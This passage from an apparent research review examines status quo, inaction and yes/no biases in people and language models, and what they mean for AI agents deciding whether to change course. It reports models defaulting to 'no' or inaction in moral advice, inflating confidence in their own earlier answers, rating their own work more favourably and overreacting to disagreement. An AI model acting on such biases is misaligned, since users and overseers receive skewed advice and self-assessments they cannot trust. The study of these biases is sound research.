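Loss aversion can't fully explain status quo bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the bias in questions that don't describe any gains or losses. Gal (2006), in *Inertia and loss aversion*, asked people whether they would swap a quarter minted in Denver for one minted in Philadelphia, and more than 85% kept the coin they had, even though they would have lost nothing by trading. Gal argues that people who are indifferent need a reason to act, and a gate likewise keeps the existing option when there is a tie.

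If people mainly dislike acting, they should give up the current option when keeping it requires action. Ritov and Baron tested this with scenarios in which change happens unless somebody prevents it, and people preferred to do nothing even though that brought the change. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports two more results from that work. People showed no preference for the status quo when both options required action, and they still preferred the option that required no action when both options changed the status quo.

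Later experiments suggest that status quo bias is more than a preference for inaction. Maurice Schweitzer found that people preferred the status quo even when inaction wasn't an option, and Baron and Ritov's own 1994 experiments also found a separate preference for the current state. The usual experiment, in which keeping the current option means doing nothing, therefore measures both preferences together.

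The preference for inaction can be large. In an earlier study by Ritov and Baron, people imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Most would vaccinate their child only if the vaccine killed well under 9 in 10,000. On average, this group would accept at most about 5 vaccine deaths per 10,000, so they wanted vaccinating to be about twice as safe as not vaccinating.

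People were much less reluctant to vaccinate if they learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway. Baron and Ritov suggest that people had been counting vaccine deaths as a loss and prevented flu deaths as a separate gain. If people take doing nothing as their starting point, loss aversion would then lead them to prefer inaction. Loss aversion and a bias toward inaction may therefore partly describe the same thing.

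Regret could add to both. Baron and Ritov described two investors who each made 6,000 shekels and could have made 10,000. One had kept his shares and the other had switched to new ones. Of 62 students, 68% thought the investor who had done nothing would feel better. When the investors instead got the better of the two possible outcomes, 58% thought the one who had switched would feel better, although that majority was too small to rule out chance.

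In *A regret-induced status quo bias*, Nicolle, Fleming and colleagues (2011) studied regret during a difficult visual task with immediate feedback. People felt more regret after wrongly rejecting a default answer than after wrongly accepting one. Someone who expects that difference has a reason to keep the default regardless of which option is better.

### When the choice is hard

People may also stick with the existing option to avoid a difficult decision. To separate this motive from loss aversion, Dean changed the number of options while keeping the status quo the same (*Status Quo Bias in Large and Small Choice Sets*, 2008).

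Suppose a client booked on flight A would switch to B if those were the only two flights. If the client has a settled ranking, adding C and D might lead them to choose one of those, but it shouldn't lead them to keep A, which they rank below B. This is true even if their ranking favours A because it is the current flight. But a client who finds four flights too many to compare might well give up and keep A.

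Dean's participants chose between lotteries, and they became more likely to keep the one they already had as the list grew. This happened even when the added lotteries were plainly worse than others on the list and therefore easy to rule out, so the length of the list seems to have been enough. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's result is weaker. They found that the current option's advantage grew relative to the share it would have had if it were not the current option, but Dean points out that they did not establish that more people chose it as the list grew.

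When the list of options was short, avoidance didn't explain people's choices. If people keep the current option only to avoid a hard decision, having one can make them choose it more often but can't change how they rank the others. Yet when Dean started people with a moderately risky lottery, some switched to a much riskier one. The current option had changed what they wanted, which fits explanations based on preferences.

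Showing people every option at once doesn't guarantee that they will choose in one stage. Faced with a long list, they may in effect add a first stage themselves by asking whether to bother changing. Dean suggests breaking long lists into a series of shorter choices.

The same thing can happen with only two options if the evidence is unclear. In *Overcoming status quo bias in the human brain*, Fleming, Thomas and Dolan (2010) had people judge whether a tennis ball had landed in or out. On each trial, the computer marked one call as the default. Participants kept holding down a key to accept it, or switched to another key to reject it. They favoured the default on difficult balls but not on easy ones, and they made more errors when they accepted it than when they rejected it.

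The participants made more misses than false alarms, in the sense used for gates, and the imbalance came from the cases that were hardest to see. Doctors who wait for a statistically significant result show the same pattern in small trials. But participants in the tennis task accepted the default by leaving a finger where it was, so the task can't distinguish a preference for the default from a preference for inaction.

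A mentally demanding conversation beforehand can have a similar effect. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had a chatbot give 1,648 people classic decision problems, including the portfolio, budget and academic-job questions. Some participants first answered simple questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others compared musicians whose fees and ratings depended on those of earlier musicians, and had to remember the last one. The second group reported more mental effort. The extra load significantly strengthened the biases, but only in some cases.

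Their other experiment, reported in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), gave 1,100 people only the three status quo questions and again found a robust bias. In both studies, language models that received the participants' demographic details and chat transcripts reproduced the human bias. In the larger study, the GPT-4 models matched it more closely than GPT-5 or open-source models did. But the models were predicting what particular people would do, so this doesn't establish that they favour the status quo in their own decisions.

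### Pilots who carry on landing

Under the usual rule, airline pilots must have a "stabilised" approach by the time the aircraft is 1,000 feet above the airport, or 500 feet in clear weather. The aircraft must be on the right path, at the right speed, set up for landing and not sinking too fast. If it isn't, the crew must go around, which means breaking off the approach, climbing away and trying again.

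Flight crews usually continue to land even when their approach is unstable. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) reported that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, where the crew abandons the landing and climbs away.

A literal preference for inaction can't explain why crews continue unstable approaches, because landing an aircraft takes constant work. The crew is continuing an action, so this case resembles an AI agent in the middle of a plan more closely than most laboratory studies do. The Foundation explains the behaviour mainly in terms of judgement and culture. Many pilots think the criteria for a stable approach are unrealistically strict. Crews who continue tend to be less aware of how the approach is going and to talk about it less, and managers often tolerate the breach. Nearly all unstable approaches still end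 in a safe landing, so people seldom learn from experience to do otherwise.

Going around can also be dangerous. The Foundation found that about one in ten go-around reports described a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits or running low on fuel. The 3% figure shows that crews use a much higher threshold than the written one, but some landings after unstable approaches may still have been the right choice. Judging them would require comparing the risk of landing with the risk of going around in each case.

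### Which of these could a machine share?

People may favor an existing option because an earlier choice carries information. This explanation transfers most easily to language models because it doesn't depend on effort or emotion. A model that reads that a commission currently spends 70% of its budget on car safety can infer that somebody had a reason. That inference is sound if a person chose the figure carefully, but not if an experimenter assigned it at random.

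The difficulty of a choice could also matter for AI systems, because when a system can't tell which option is better, a gate keeps the current one. AI systems don't get tired, but designers can discourage long deliberation in other ways, as Paglieri and colleagues did by penalising long plans.

Regret is the hardest explanation to apply to AI, because a booking agent may not dread the client's anger. Training could still have the same effect if graders see most of the agent's false alarms and few of its misses. A model could also learn a preference for the current option, or for inaction, from the human writing it was trained on.

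The pilots can continue an unstable approach because they decide for themselves whether to go around. If a script broke off every unstable approach, the go-around rate for those approaches would be 100%, whatever anyone thought of the criteria. An agent that has to judge for itself whether its plan still meets the criteria can also decide that the plan is good enough to continue.

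## Do language models lean towards "no", inaction or the current state?

Researchers have reported that language models lean towards the current state, inaction and the word "no". The lean towards "no" is the best studied, and it varies a lot between models and between wordings of the same question.

### Inaction and "no" in moral advice

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with four chatbots on moral questions. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 are all now several generations old. In the first study, the models and 285 Americans responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. A second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas without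 changing their logic, to check whether the answers stayed the same. A third, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

The models had a much stronger omission bias than the people. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required doing nothing.

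The models also leaned towards "no". The researchers asked about a behaviour and then about its opposite, so a consistent person would answer "no" to one question and "yes" to the other. People's answers shifted by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two wordings, while the shift in the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. A model with a strong lean might advise someone against leaving a meeting to help a roommate, and also against staying in the meeting.

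Reversing the question shows whether a model favours "no" or inaction, but not whether it favours inaction or the current state. One question was about a person who hates their job, though the job helps many people. Staying requires no action and keeps things as they are, so a model that recommends staying could be favouring either. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need scenarios like Ritov and Baron's, in which change happens unless somebody acts.

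The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. One had only learned to predict text, one had extra training to behave as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, had extra training on data from psychology experiments. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases. Cheung and colleagues therefore suspect that companies introduce or amplify these biases when they train models to behave in ways the companies and their users approve of.

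This is fairly good evidence against the idea that models simply absorb the biases from human writing, since all three versions learned from the same text. But it comes from one family of models, and it doesn't show which part of chatbot training might be responsible. For example, graders could produce an omission bias by penalizing bad advice to act more than bad advice to wait, but the comparison doesn't test this.

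### Tests of the current state

Some experiments test language models directly for status quo bias. In 2023 work by Horton, cited in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane et al., 2025), models showed a status quo bias similar to people's. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin et al., 2024) tests 20 models for 30 cognitive biases, including status quo bias, with 30,000 questions. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so their results are a poor guide to how large the bias is today.

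More capable models won't necessarily have less status-quo bias. *Behavioral Economics of AI* tested several families of models with a wide range of experiments that economists and psychologists had designed for people. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. Choosing a flight involves both, so an advanced agent might predict flight A's arrival time accurately and still favor that flight too much because the client is already booked on it.

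### How labels can create a preference

A model can also seem to favour action or inaction because of how the experimenter labels the options. Oh and Demberg (2025) showed this in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, using dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. An earlier study had used such dilemmas to measure nine preferences, including whether the car should continue ahead or swerve. Oh and Demberg repeated it with 50,000 scenarios and Llama 2, a small model from 2023. As in the earlier study, the model favoured swerving, the active option.

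They then changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and almost all of the model's preferences reversed. With the new labels, the model nearly always chose "(B)" or declined to choose. The earlier study had not balanced features such as age across the two labels, so a preference for one label looked like a preference for saving certain people.

Llama 2 is far weaker than current models, so its failure is little evidence of how they would handle the same dilemmas. But experimenters could make the same mistake with any model. If an experimenter always lists the current flight first, for example, a model that favours the first option will appear to have status quo bias.

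### Is it the word "no"?

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, by roughly 10% on one estimate. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) expected language models to do the same but found that they did not. He gave five models questions about legal texts in several wordings. The neutral version offered two descriptions, such as "valid" or "void". Another version asked "Is this clause valid?" and required a yes or no.

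In English, switching to yes/no raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" in all five models, by 31% to 203%. GPT-4o went from 1,265 such answers to 2,145, out of 3,394. In German and Polish, the number rose in some models and fell in others.

Braun concludes that in English the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. His main evidence is a version that asks "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means that the clause is valid. He reports that "no" became more common in this version too, in four of the five models. But he compares these answers with the neutral answers for "void". Since "no" means "valid" here, we can instead compare them with the neutral answers for "valid", and then "no" became less common in all five models.

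A simpler check is to count how often a model says "no" when asked both "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" about the same statement. A consistent model says "no" to exactly one of the two questions, so "no" should make up half of its answers. In Braun's English counts, "no" makes up 51% of GPT-4o's answers and 35% to 40% of the other four models' answers, so GPT-4o doesn't lean towards "no" and the other four lean towards "yes".

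The models did reject the first description more often under both wordings than in the neutral version, calling more clauses void whether that required a "no" or a "yes". They may have applied a stricter standard when judging one description than when choosing between two, or the neutral version may have favoured whichever description came first.

Some of the extra "no" answers were correct, so we can't judge which wording gives better answers just from how often a model says "no". Switching to yes/no questions raised the number of correct "no" answers from Mistral's model by 181% and wrong ones by 49%. For Google's Gemma, correct ones rose by 117% and wrong ones by 330%.

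Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar negative lean and tested more carefully whether it comes from the word "no". They asked five models, most of them from 2024, to play survey respondents and judge 210 statements, including one that abortion should be a legal option. When the models rated the statements from 0 to 10, 74.5% of ratings were above the midpoint, which the study counted as support. Support fell to 60.7% when the models had to answer yes or no.

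The words "yes" and "no" didn't cause most of this drop. When the models answered with digits instead, support was 65.7% with 1 for support and 0 for opposition, and 58.7% with the digits swapped. Some of the drop may not be bias, because a respondent who rates a statement 6 out of 10 might reasonably decline to say "yes" to it.

In a second task, the models judged 213 news headlines that people had already rated, which gave an independent standard. On a graded scale, the models' ratings did not lean consistently in either direction compared with the human ones. But when the models had to choose between two arbitrary letters, K and L, the share of headlines they judged positive fell from 39.9% to 24.6%. Since neither letter means "no", this lean is towards the negative judgement rather than the word "no".

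In the same task, the models also leaned towards the word "no". They judged 23.2% of headlines positive when asked "Is this headline positive?", but 59.3% when asked "Is this headline negative?", where "no" counted as a positive judgement. Across both questions, 68% of their answers were "no". The models therefore leaned both towards "no" and towards negative judgements, and the leaning towards "no" was stronger when the two conflicted in the second question.

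### Saying "no" for lack of knowledge

Models may also answer "no" because they lack the relevant knowledge. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) sorted questions by whether each of four models could answer them correctly, got them wrong, or had too little knowledge to answer. They then asked each question in two forms, one requiring a yes or no and the other offering a choice between two full statements. A model that believes the negative answer should choose it equally often in both forms.

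When the models lacked the relevant knowledge, the yes/no form produced an extra lean towards "no" in 24 of 28 combinations of model and question set. The lean was weaker when a model had an answer, even a wrong one. Song and colleagues describe "no" as a shortcut that models use when they have nothing better to base an answer on.

A booking agent that asks itself "Is there a better flight than A?" before searching can't know the answer, so a habit of saying "no" when it doesn't know would tend to keep the client on flight A.

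Giving the models a relevant passage or letting them answer "unanswerable" reduced their lean towards "no". But the extra option also led them to abandon some correct answers. On questions it had the knowledge to answer, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed about 60% of its correct "no" answers to "unanswerable", compared with 9% of its correct "yes" answers. Asking the models to reason step by step usually strengthened this lean towards "no".

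### Separating the word, its position and the verdict

The most detailed and most recent study, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), collected 1.35 million answers from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. The questions covered 20 moral dilemmas, nearly all taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. In each, one option causes harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other follows the rule.

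The basic test is a pair of questions, "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", about the greater-good option. Let p₊ be how often the model favours that option when it has to say "yes" to do so, and p₋ how often it favours it when it has to say "no". Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model says "no" to each question 70% of the time. It favours the greater-good option 30% of the time in the first question and 70% in the second. Its stance is 0.3 + 0.7 − 1 = 0, so it has no overall preference between the options, and its bias is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. In general, the share of "no" answers across the pair is (1 − bias)/2.

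Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91, the largest in the study. It answered "no" to about 95% of the questions, so its answers to any one question are very weak evidence of its view of the dilemma.

A bias towards "no" can come from the word itself, its position among the options or the verdict it expresses. Huang separates the first two by changing the instruction from "yes or no" to "no or yes". In Sonnet 4.5, that change alone reduced the bias from −0.91 to about −0.48. The average of the two figures, −0.70, is the bias towards the word "no" regardless of its position. Half the difference, −0.21, is the bias towards whichever option comes last.

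To isolate the verdict, Huang replaces the words with neutral labels. The model answers A or B, where A means "yes" in half the versions and "no" in the other half, and the order of the options also varies. With two verbs, two meanings for A and two orders, there are eight versions of each question. Averaging across them cancels any preference for a letter or a position. This leaves verdict attachment, a preference for the affirmative or the negative verdict, whatever word or label expresses it. Sonnet 4.5 favored the word "no" and the last position, but its verdict attachment was +0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

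By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, run without reasoning, had a bias of only −0.08 in the ordinary yes/no test, which could be chance, but with neutral labels its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest in the study. It gave the affirmative answer 71% of the time across questions that should have balanced out. The result was similar with the labels 1 and 2, and with plus and minus signs.

These two findings are consistent if Luna tends both to affirm and to favour the word "no", and these tendencies happen to cancel when it answers in words. An audit that only reversed yes/no questions would rate Luna among the least biased models and miss the bias that appears when it answers with a digit or a letter.

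The result also depends on how the experimenter reverses the question. Huang retested three models with pairs of questions about opposite actions, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". The table compares the two methods. Negative numbers mean a lean towards "no", the last position or the negative verdict.

| Model, without reasoning | How the question changes | Yes/no bias | Word | Position | Verdict (A/B labels) |
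|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verb only | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Opposite action | −0.96 | −0.85 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Verb only | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Opposite action | −0.94 | −0.58 | −0.36 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Verb only | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Opposite action | −0.35 | −0.29 | −0.06 | +0.13 |

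The two Claude models leaned heavily towards "no" with both kinds of question. Luna leaned clearly towards "no" only when the questions asked about opposite actions, and its verdict attachment was then no longer distinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that somebody torn over a dilemma can partly approve and partly oppose an action, but can't both take it and not take it.

The second method is closer to what happens in a gate, where the natural way to reverse "Should I change the booking?" is to ask "Should I keep the booking?" So Luna's lean towards "no" probably matters more for gates than its large verdict attachment.

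Huang also ran Cheung and colleagues' original question pairs on these newer models. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each answered "no" to both questions in 94% of pairs, and Luna did so in 39%. Listing "no" before "yes" cut Haiku's figure to 28%, but Sonnet's fell only to 79% and Luna's hardly changed. The bias that Cheung and colleagues found in 2024 models clearly persisted in these later ones, although Huang ran the tests with reasoning switched off.

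All 23 configurations had at least one measurable bias, but the models did not all lean in the same direction. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes". In the main yes/no test, both Gemini models favoured the first position, while the Claude models with a sizeable position effect favoured the last. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted its biases, so one standard adjustment can't correct for them.

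### Why wording matters most in close calls

These biases are largest when a model has no strong view. To show this, Huang measured each model's view without relying on yes/no answers. The models rated how acceptable each option was, on scales with 24 combinations of wording and format. The difference between the two options' ratings gives a stance θ between −1 and +1, which stayed fairly stable across the 24 versions.

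A simple formula then describes the yes/no answers:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. m measures how far the wording shifts the model's answer, and a negative m is a shift towards "no". s measures how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other as its stance changes. When s is small, even a slight preference produces a firm answer.

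With m = −0.2 and s = 0.2, close to the values for the word effect in Claude Opus 5 without reasoning, a model that is evenly balanced between the two options (θ = 0) favours the greater-good option 27% of the time if that requires a "yes" and 73% if it requires a "no". When the model strongly prefers that option (θ = 0.8), the figures are 95% and 99%. The pull towards "no" is equally strong in both cases, but it changes many answers only when the model is evenly balanced.

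People showed a similar pattern in the tennis experiment. So for the booking agent, wording is unlikely to matter if the airline has cancelled flight A, but it could easily decide the outcome if flight B is only slightly better.

This also means a low bias score can be misleading. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to evenly split on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis and still showed almost no word effect, so it seems to be robust. Gemini 3 Flash was close to evenly split on only three. Its low score mostly reflects a lack of hard cases, and the formula suggests the model has two sizeable biases pulling in opposite directions. Testing a gate only on obvious cases could likewise hide its biases.

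Huang tested the formula by using it to predict Haiku 4.5's answers to ten new dilemmas, five of them about AI. It predicted an average word effect of −0.44, and the actual effect was −0.49. It predicted an average position effect of −0.37, and the actual effect was −0.32, though the earlier average would have been a slightly closer prediction. The overall lean carried over to the new dilemmas, but the formula was poor at predicting how much each dilemma would be affected.

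### What reasoning repairs

Letting a model reason before it answers often reduces its yes/no bias. Reasoning moved Sonnet 4.5's bias 0.70 closer to zero, which removed most of it. The reduction was about 0.3 for both Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5.

But reasoning doesn't remove every bias. Maximum reasoning nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 4.6's position effect, but its pull towards "no" remained. GPT-5.4 mini had almost no yes/no bias without reasoning, a bias of +0.19 with a little reasoning, and +0.11 with a lot. Luna's yes/no bias stayed the same at every reasoning level, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22, a change that measuring only yes/no bias would have missed.

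Models don't always reason when asked to, either. On the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of its answers, and Sonnet 5 produced none in 99.1%. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), it typically used seven. A model capable of long deliberation may therefore answer a gate's short yes/no question instantly.

These results seem to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that step-by-step reasoning strengthens the lean towards "no". Two differences between the studies could explain this. Song and colleagues used older models, which lacked the extensive reasoning training that newer ones get. Those models also leaned most strongly towards "no" on factual questions where they lacked knowledge, which more thinking can't supply, whereas Huang's dilemmas contain all the information the model needs.

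### Asking for a decision in plain words

The biases in Huang's tests depend on the form of the answer, so one remedy is to give the model the dilemma and have it describe in its own words what it would do, without a yes/no question or a list of labels. A second model then records which option the first model chose, or that it didn't commit to either.

Models rarely avoided the question by hedging. Two judge models from different companies both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 free-text answers. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and disagreed only about whether a model had made a decision. Changing the order or names of the options given to the judges didn't reverse any decision.

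The free-text decisions matched the models' ratings of the same dilemmas, with a typical correlation of 0.87. This is better evidence that the method works than agreement between judges, which only shows that the answers are easy to read. In most models, the free-text decisions matched the averaged yes/no answers equally well. In Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, though, the correlation was 0.84 with the ratings and only 0.70 with the averaged yes/no answers. Averaging recovers little information when a model answers "no" 95% of the time.

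Free-text answers don't remove an agent's preference for inaction or the current state, because the agent can still express it in a full sentence. They only prevent the answer's label from adding another bias.

### What a lean does to a gate

These studies mostly use single questions about moral dilemmas or short texts. None follows an agent through a task, where it can look things up, see the results of its actions and reread its earlier decisions. The studies suggest which biases a gate might have, but those biases may be much larger or smaller in an agent at work.

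If a similar lean does appear in a gate, its effect depends on how the question is worded, as in the flight example. A lean towards "no" favours staying when the question is "Should we change?" and changing when it is "Should we continue?". A lean towards "yes" or the affirmative verdict does the reverse.

Suppose the booking agent has Luna's yes/no bias of −0.35 from the test with opposite actions. When staying and switching are equally good, it would answer "no" about 67% of the time. About 67% of clients would then stay on their current flight if the question were "Should I change the booking?", but only 33% would if it were "Should I keep the booking?"

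Other biases can hide this effect or add to it. Suppose the agent also prefers inaction, and that each bias alone would produce the answer it favours 73% of the time in an evenly balanced case. Under "Should I change the booking?", both biases favour staying, and the formula for close calls gives an 88% chance that the client keeps flight A. Under "Should I keep the booking?", the bias towards "no" favours changing and the bias towards inaction favours staying, so the chance is 50%. The second question therefore makes the agent look neutral even though it has both biases.

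That balance might not hold for a different model. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to about 95% of Huang's approve/oppose questions, and Sonnet 5 to about 46%. If a designer chose the "keep" wording so that Sonnet 4.5's lean towards "no" would offset a preference for inaction, upgrading to Sonnet 5 would remove the offset but not the preference for inaction.

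## Do language models judge their own earlier choices fairly?

When a gate is part of a running conversation, the model can see that it chose the current course itself. It rereads the conversation each time it responds, and markers in the text show which parts came from the user and which from the model. The booking agent remembers Monday's booking only through this text, so when it considers on Wednesday whether to keep flight A, it reads its own statement that flight A is the best choice. A fresh question could contain the same flights, prices and times without that statement.

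Sometimes the earlier choice deserves weight, because the agent may have chosen A after reading a long list of the client's preferences that has since dropped out of the conversation. But if all the facts are still there, the agent can work out the answer again, so seeing its earlier choice should make little difference to its confidence. An agent with choice-supportive bias still becomes more confident when it sees that choice.

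### Showing a model its own answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias by hiding a model's earlier answer from it. In the main experiment, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. It got about three quarters of such questions right.

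The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. This method let the model answer again with no record of its first answer in the conversation. People can't be tested this way because they remember what they said.

A second message asked the model for a final answer. In half the conditions, the model could still see its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. The message also described another language model that agreed, disagreed, or had its answer blanked out. It gave this adviser's accuracy as anything from 50% (no better than chance) to 100%. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could choose its answers and accuracy freely.

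The model changed 13.1% of its first answers when it could see them and 32.5% when it couldn't. When the advice opposed its first answer, these rates rose to 39.2% and 85.0%. When it could see its first answer and got no advice, it always kept that answer.

Keeping the answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, even though that last result looks like the clearest case of inertia. Changing answers at random is no better than keeping them, and the averages imply that randomness in how the model generates text and small differences in wording led it to change about 12% of its answers when they were hidden and it got no advice.

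The model's confidence is the stronger evidence of bias. Without advice, its average confidence was almost exactly right when it couldn't see its first answer, but 21 percentage points too high when it could, although seeing the answer gave it no new information.

### Is the model just copying?

A model could keep its answer by repeating it without rereading the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right. In some conversations, they then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time but its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it must have used the question as well as the visible answer.

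This rules out mere copying, but the model still kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time, averaged across the kinds of advice. It may also copy more when it doesn't know the right answer.

Another possibility is that anything written in the conversation outweighs what the model learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence was in the conversation too. The model still changed fewer visible answers (17.2%) than hidden ones (33.2%).

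The gap disappeared when the researchers told the model that a different model of similar size had given the first answer. It then changed 33.2% of the answers it could see and 31.3% of those hidden from it. This suggests the model favours its own answers, rather than whatever answer it sees first. But the researchers also told it that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to give that model's answer less weight.

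### Whose turn is the answer in?

A model can also become more confident in an answer it never chose if that answer appears in its own turn. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed each possible answer to multiple-choice questions in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked six open models how likely the answer was to be correct.

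Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the model's turn, depending on how the researchers measured it. The gap was 11 points or less for Llama 3.1 70B on every measure, but reached 46 points for Qwen3 30B when the model described its confidence in words. Presenting the answer as the user's made the models' confidence more accurate without any retraining.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, also found that ten models, including GPT-5, generally rated work more favourably when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation. Merely telling the models that they had written the work made little difference.

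Models also correct fewer mistakes in their own turns. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical mistakes in the model's turn and the user's turn, and defined the "blind spot" as

1 − (share corrected in the model's turn) / (share corrected in the user's turn).

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. At that level, a model that corrects 100 mistakes in a user's message would correct only about 36 of the same mistakes in its own turn. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was 41.4%.

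Much of this blind spot may arise because models don't recheck their answers, rather than because they defend them. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui also found that the example conversations developers use to train ordinary chatbots contain almost no self-corrections, while examples from reasoning models contain many. A gate prompts the model to recheck its answer, so it may avoid part of the problem.

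Planted mistakes may also make the problem look easier to fix than it is. When Tsui presented models' own mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So moving an agent's plan into a fresh conversation may help it find some errors, but it will still miss those it can't recognise even in someone else's work.

Asking the agent how confident it is doesn't avoid the bias either. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, finds that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer. The probabilities it assigns to the possible answers better indicate whether it is right. A gate that opens only when the agent says it is less than 70% confident in flight A may therefore stay closed because the agent has committed to A.

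### Giving in too easily

Models can also change their minds too readily when somebody disagrees with them. Bayes' rule gives the right amount to update. If a model has confidence c in its answer and an independent adviser with accuracy a chooses the other option, its new confidence should be

c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a].

Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. In Kumaran and colleagues' main experiment, when the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed the model's confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule warrants. An overreaction of that size would lower the confidence in this example to 37%, and the model would switch.

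Supporting advice had only about 1.1 times the right effect, so the model gave too much weight to disagreement rather than to advice in general. When the model could see its first answer, opposing advice still had about twice the right effect, after the researchers adjusted for the extra confidence the model gained from seeing that answer.

With two options, a model should switch to an adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own. Yet when the first answer was hidden, the model usually switched if its confidence was below 77% and the adviser was right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The cutoff rose to 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 96% for one with 70%.

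Hiding the model's first answer removed its choice-supportive bias, which had partly offset its overreaction to criticism. When the advice opposed the first answer, the model's confidence in that answer was 30 percentage points too low on average if the answer was hidden and 9 points too high if it was visible. In the larger Gemma 3 27B, confidence was 34 points too low with the answer hidden and 1 point too high with it visible.

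Other models showed the same two biases in different proportions. The table gives the share of answers that each model changed after opposing advice.

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

Without advice, GPT-4o was far less likely to change its answer when it could see it, changing 0.7% of visible answers and 35.2% of hidden ones. Opposing advice almost eliminated this difference. If the booking agent behaved like this, it would keep flight A when it reviewed the booking alone, but switch once the client said a friend had recommended B. A test without objections would reveal only the agent's reluctance to change its choice.

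### Judging one's own web search

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, the model's earlier choice was an answer. An agent also has to judge its earlier actions, such as a web search it may have worded badly. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called IBIS, which measures whether an agent continues with a search because it ran the search itself.

Each case contains a factual question, a search query and Google's results. The model must either open one of the pages or search again with a different query. Three people judged the right next step from the result summaries, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed. This left 245 cases where the results were clearly irrelevant and the model should search again, and 209 where it should open a page.

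Each case has two versions. In one, the conversation contains a message in which the model runs the search itself. In the other, the same results appear as outside information. Both versions include a reminder that the model can reject the results and search again.

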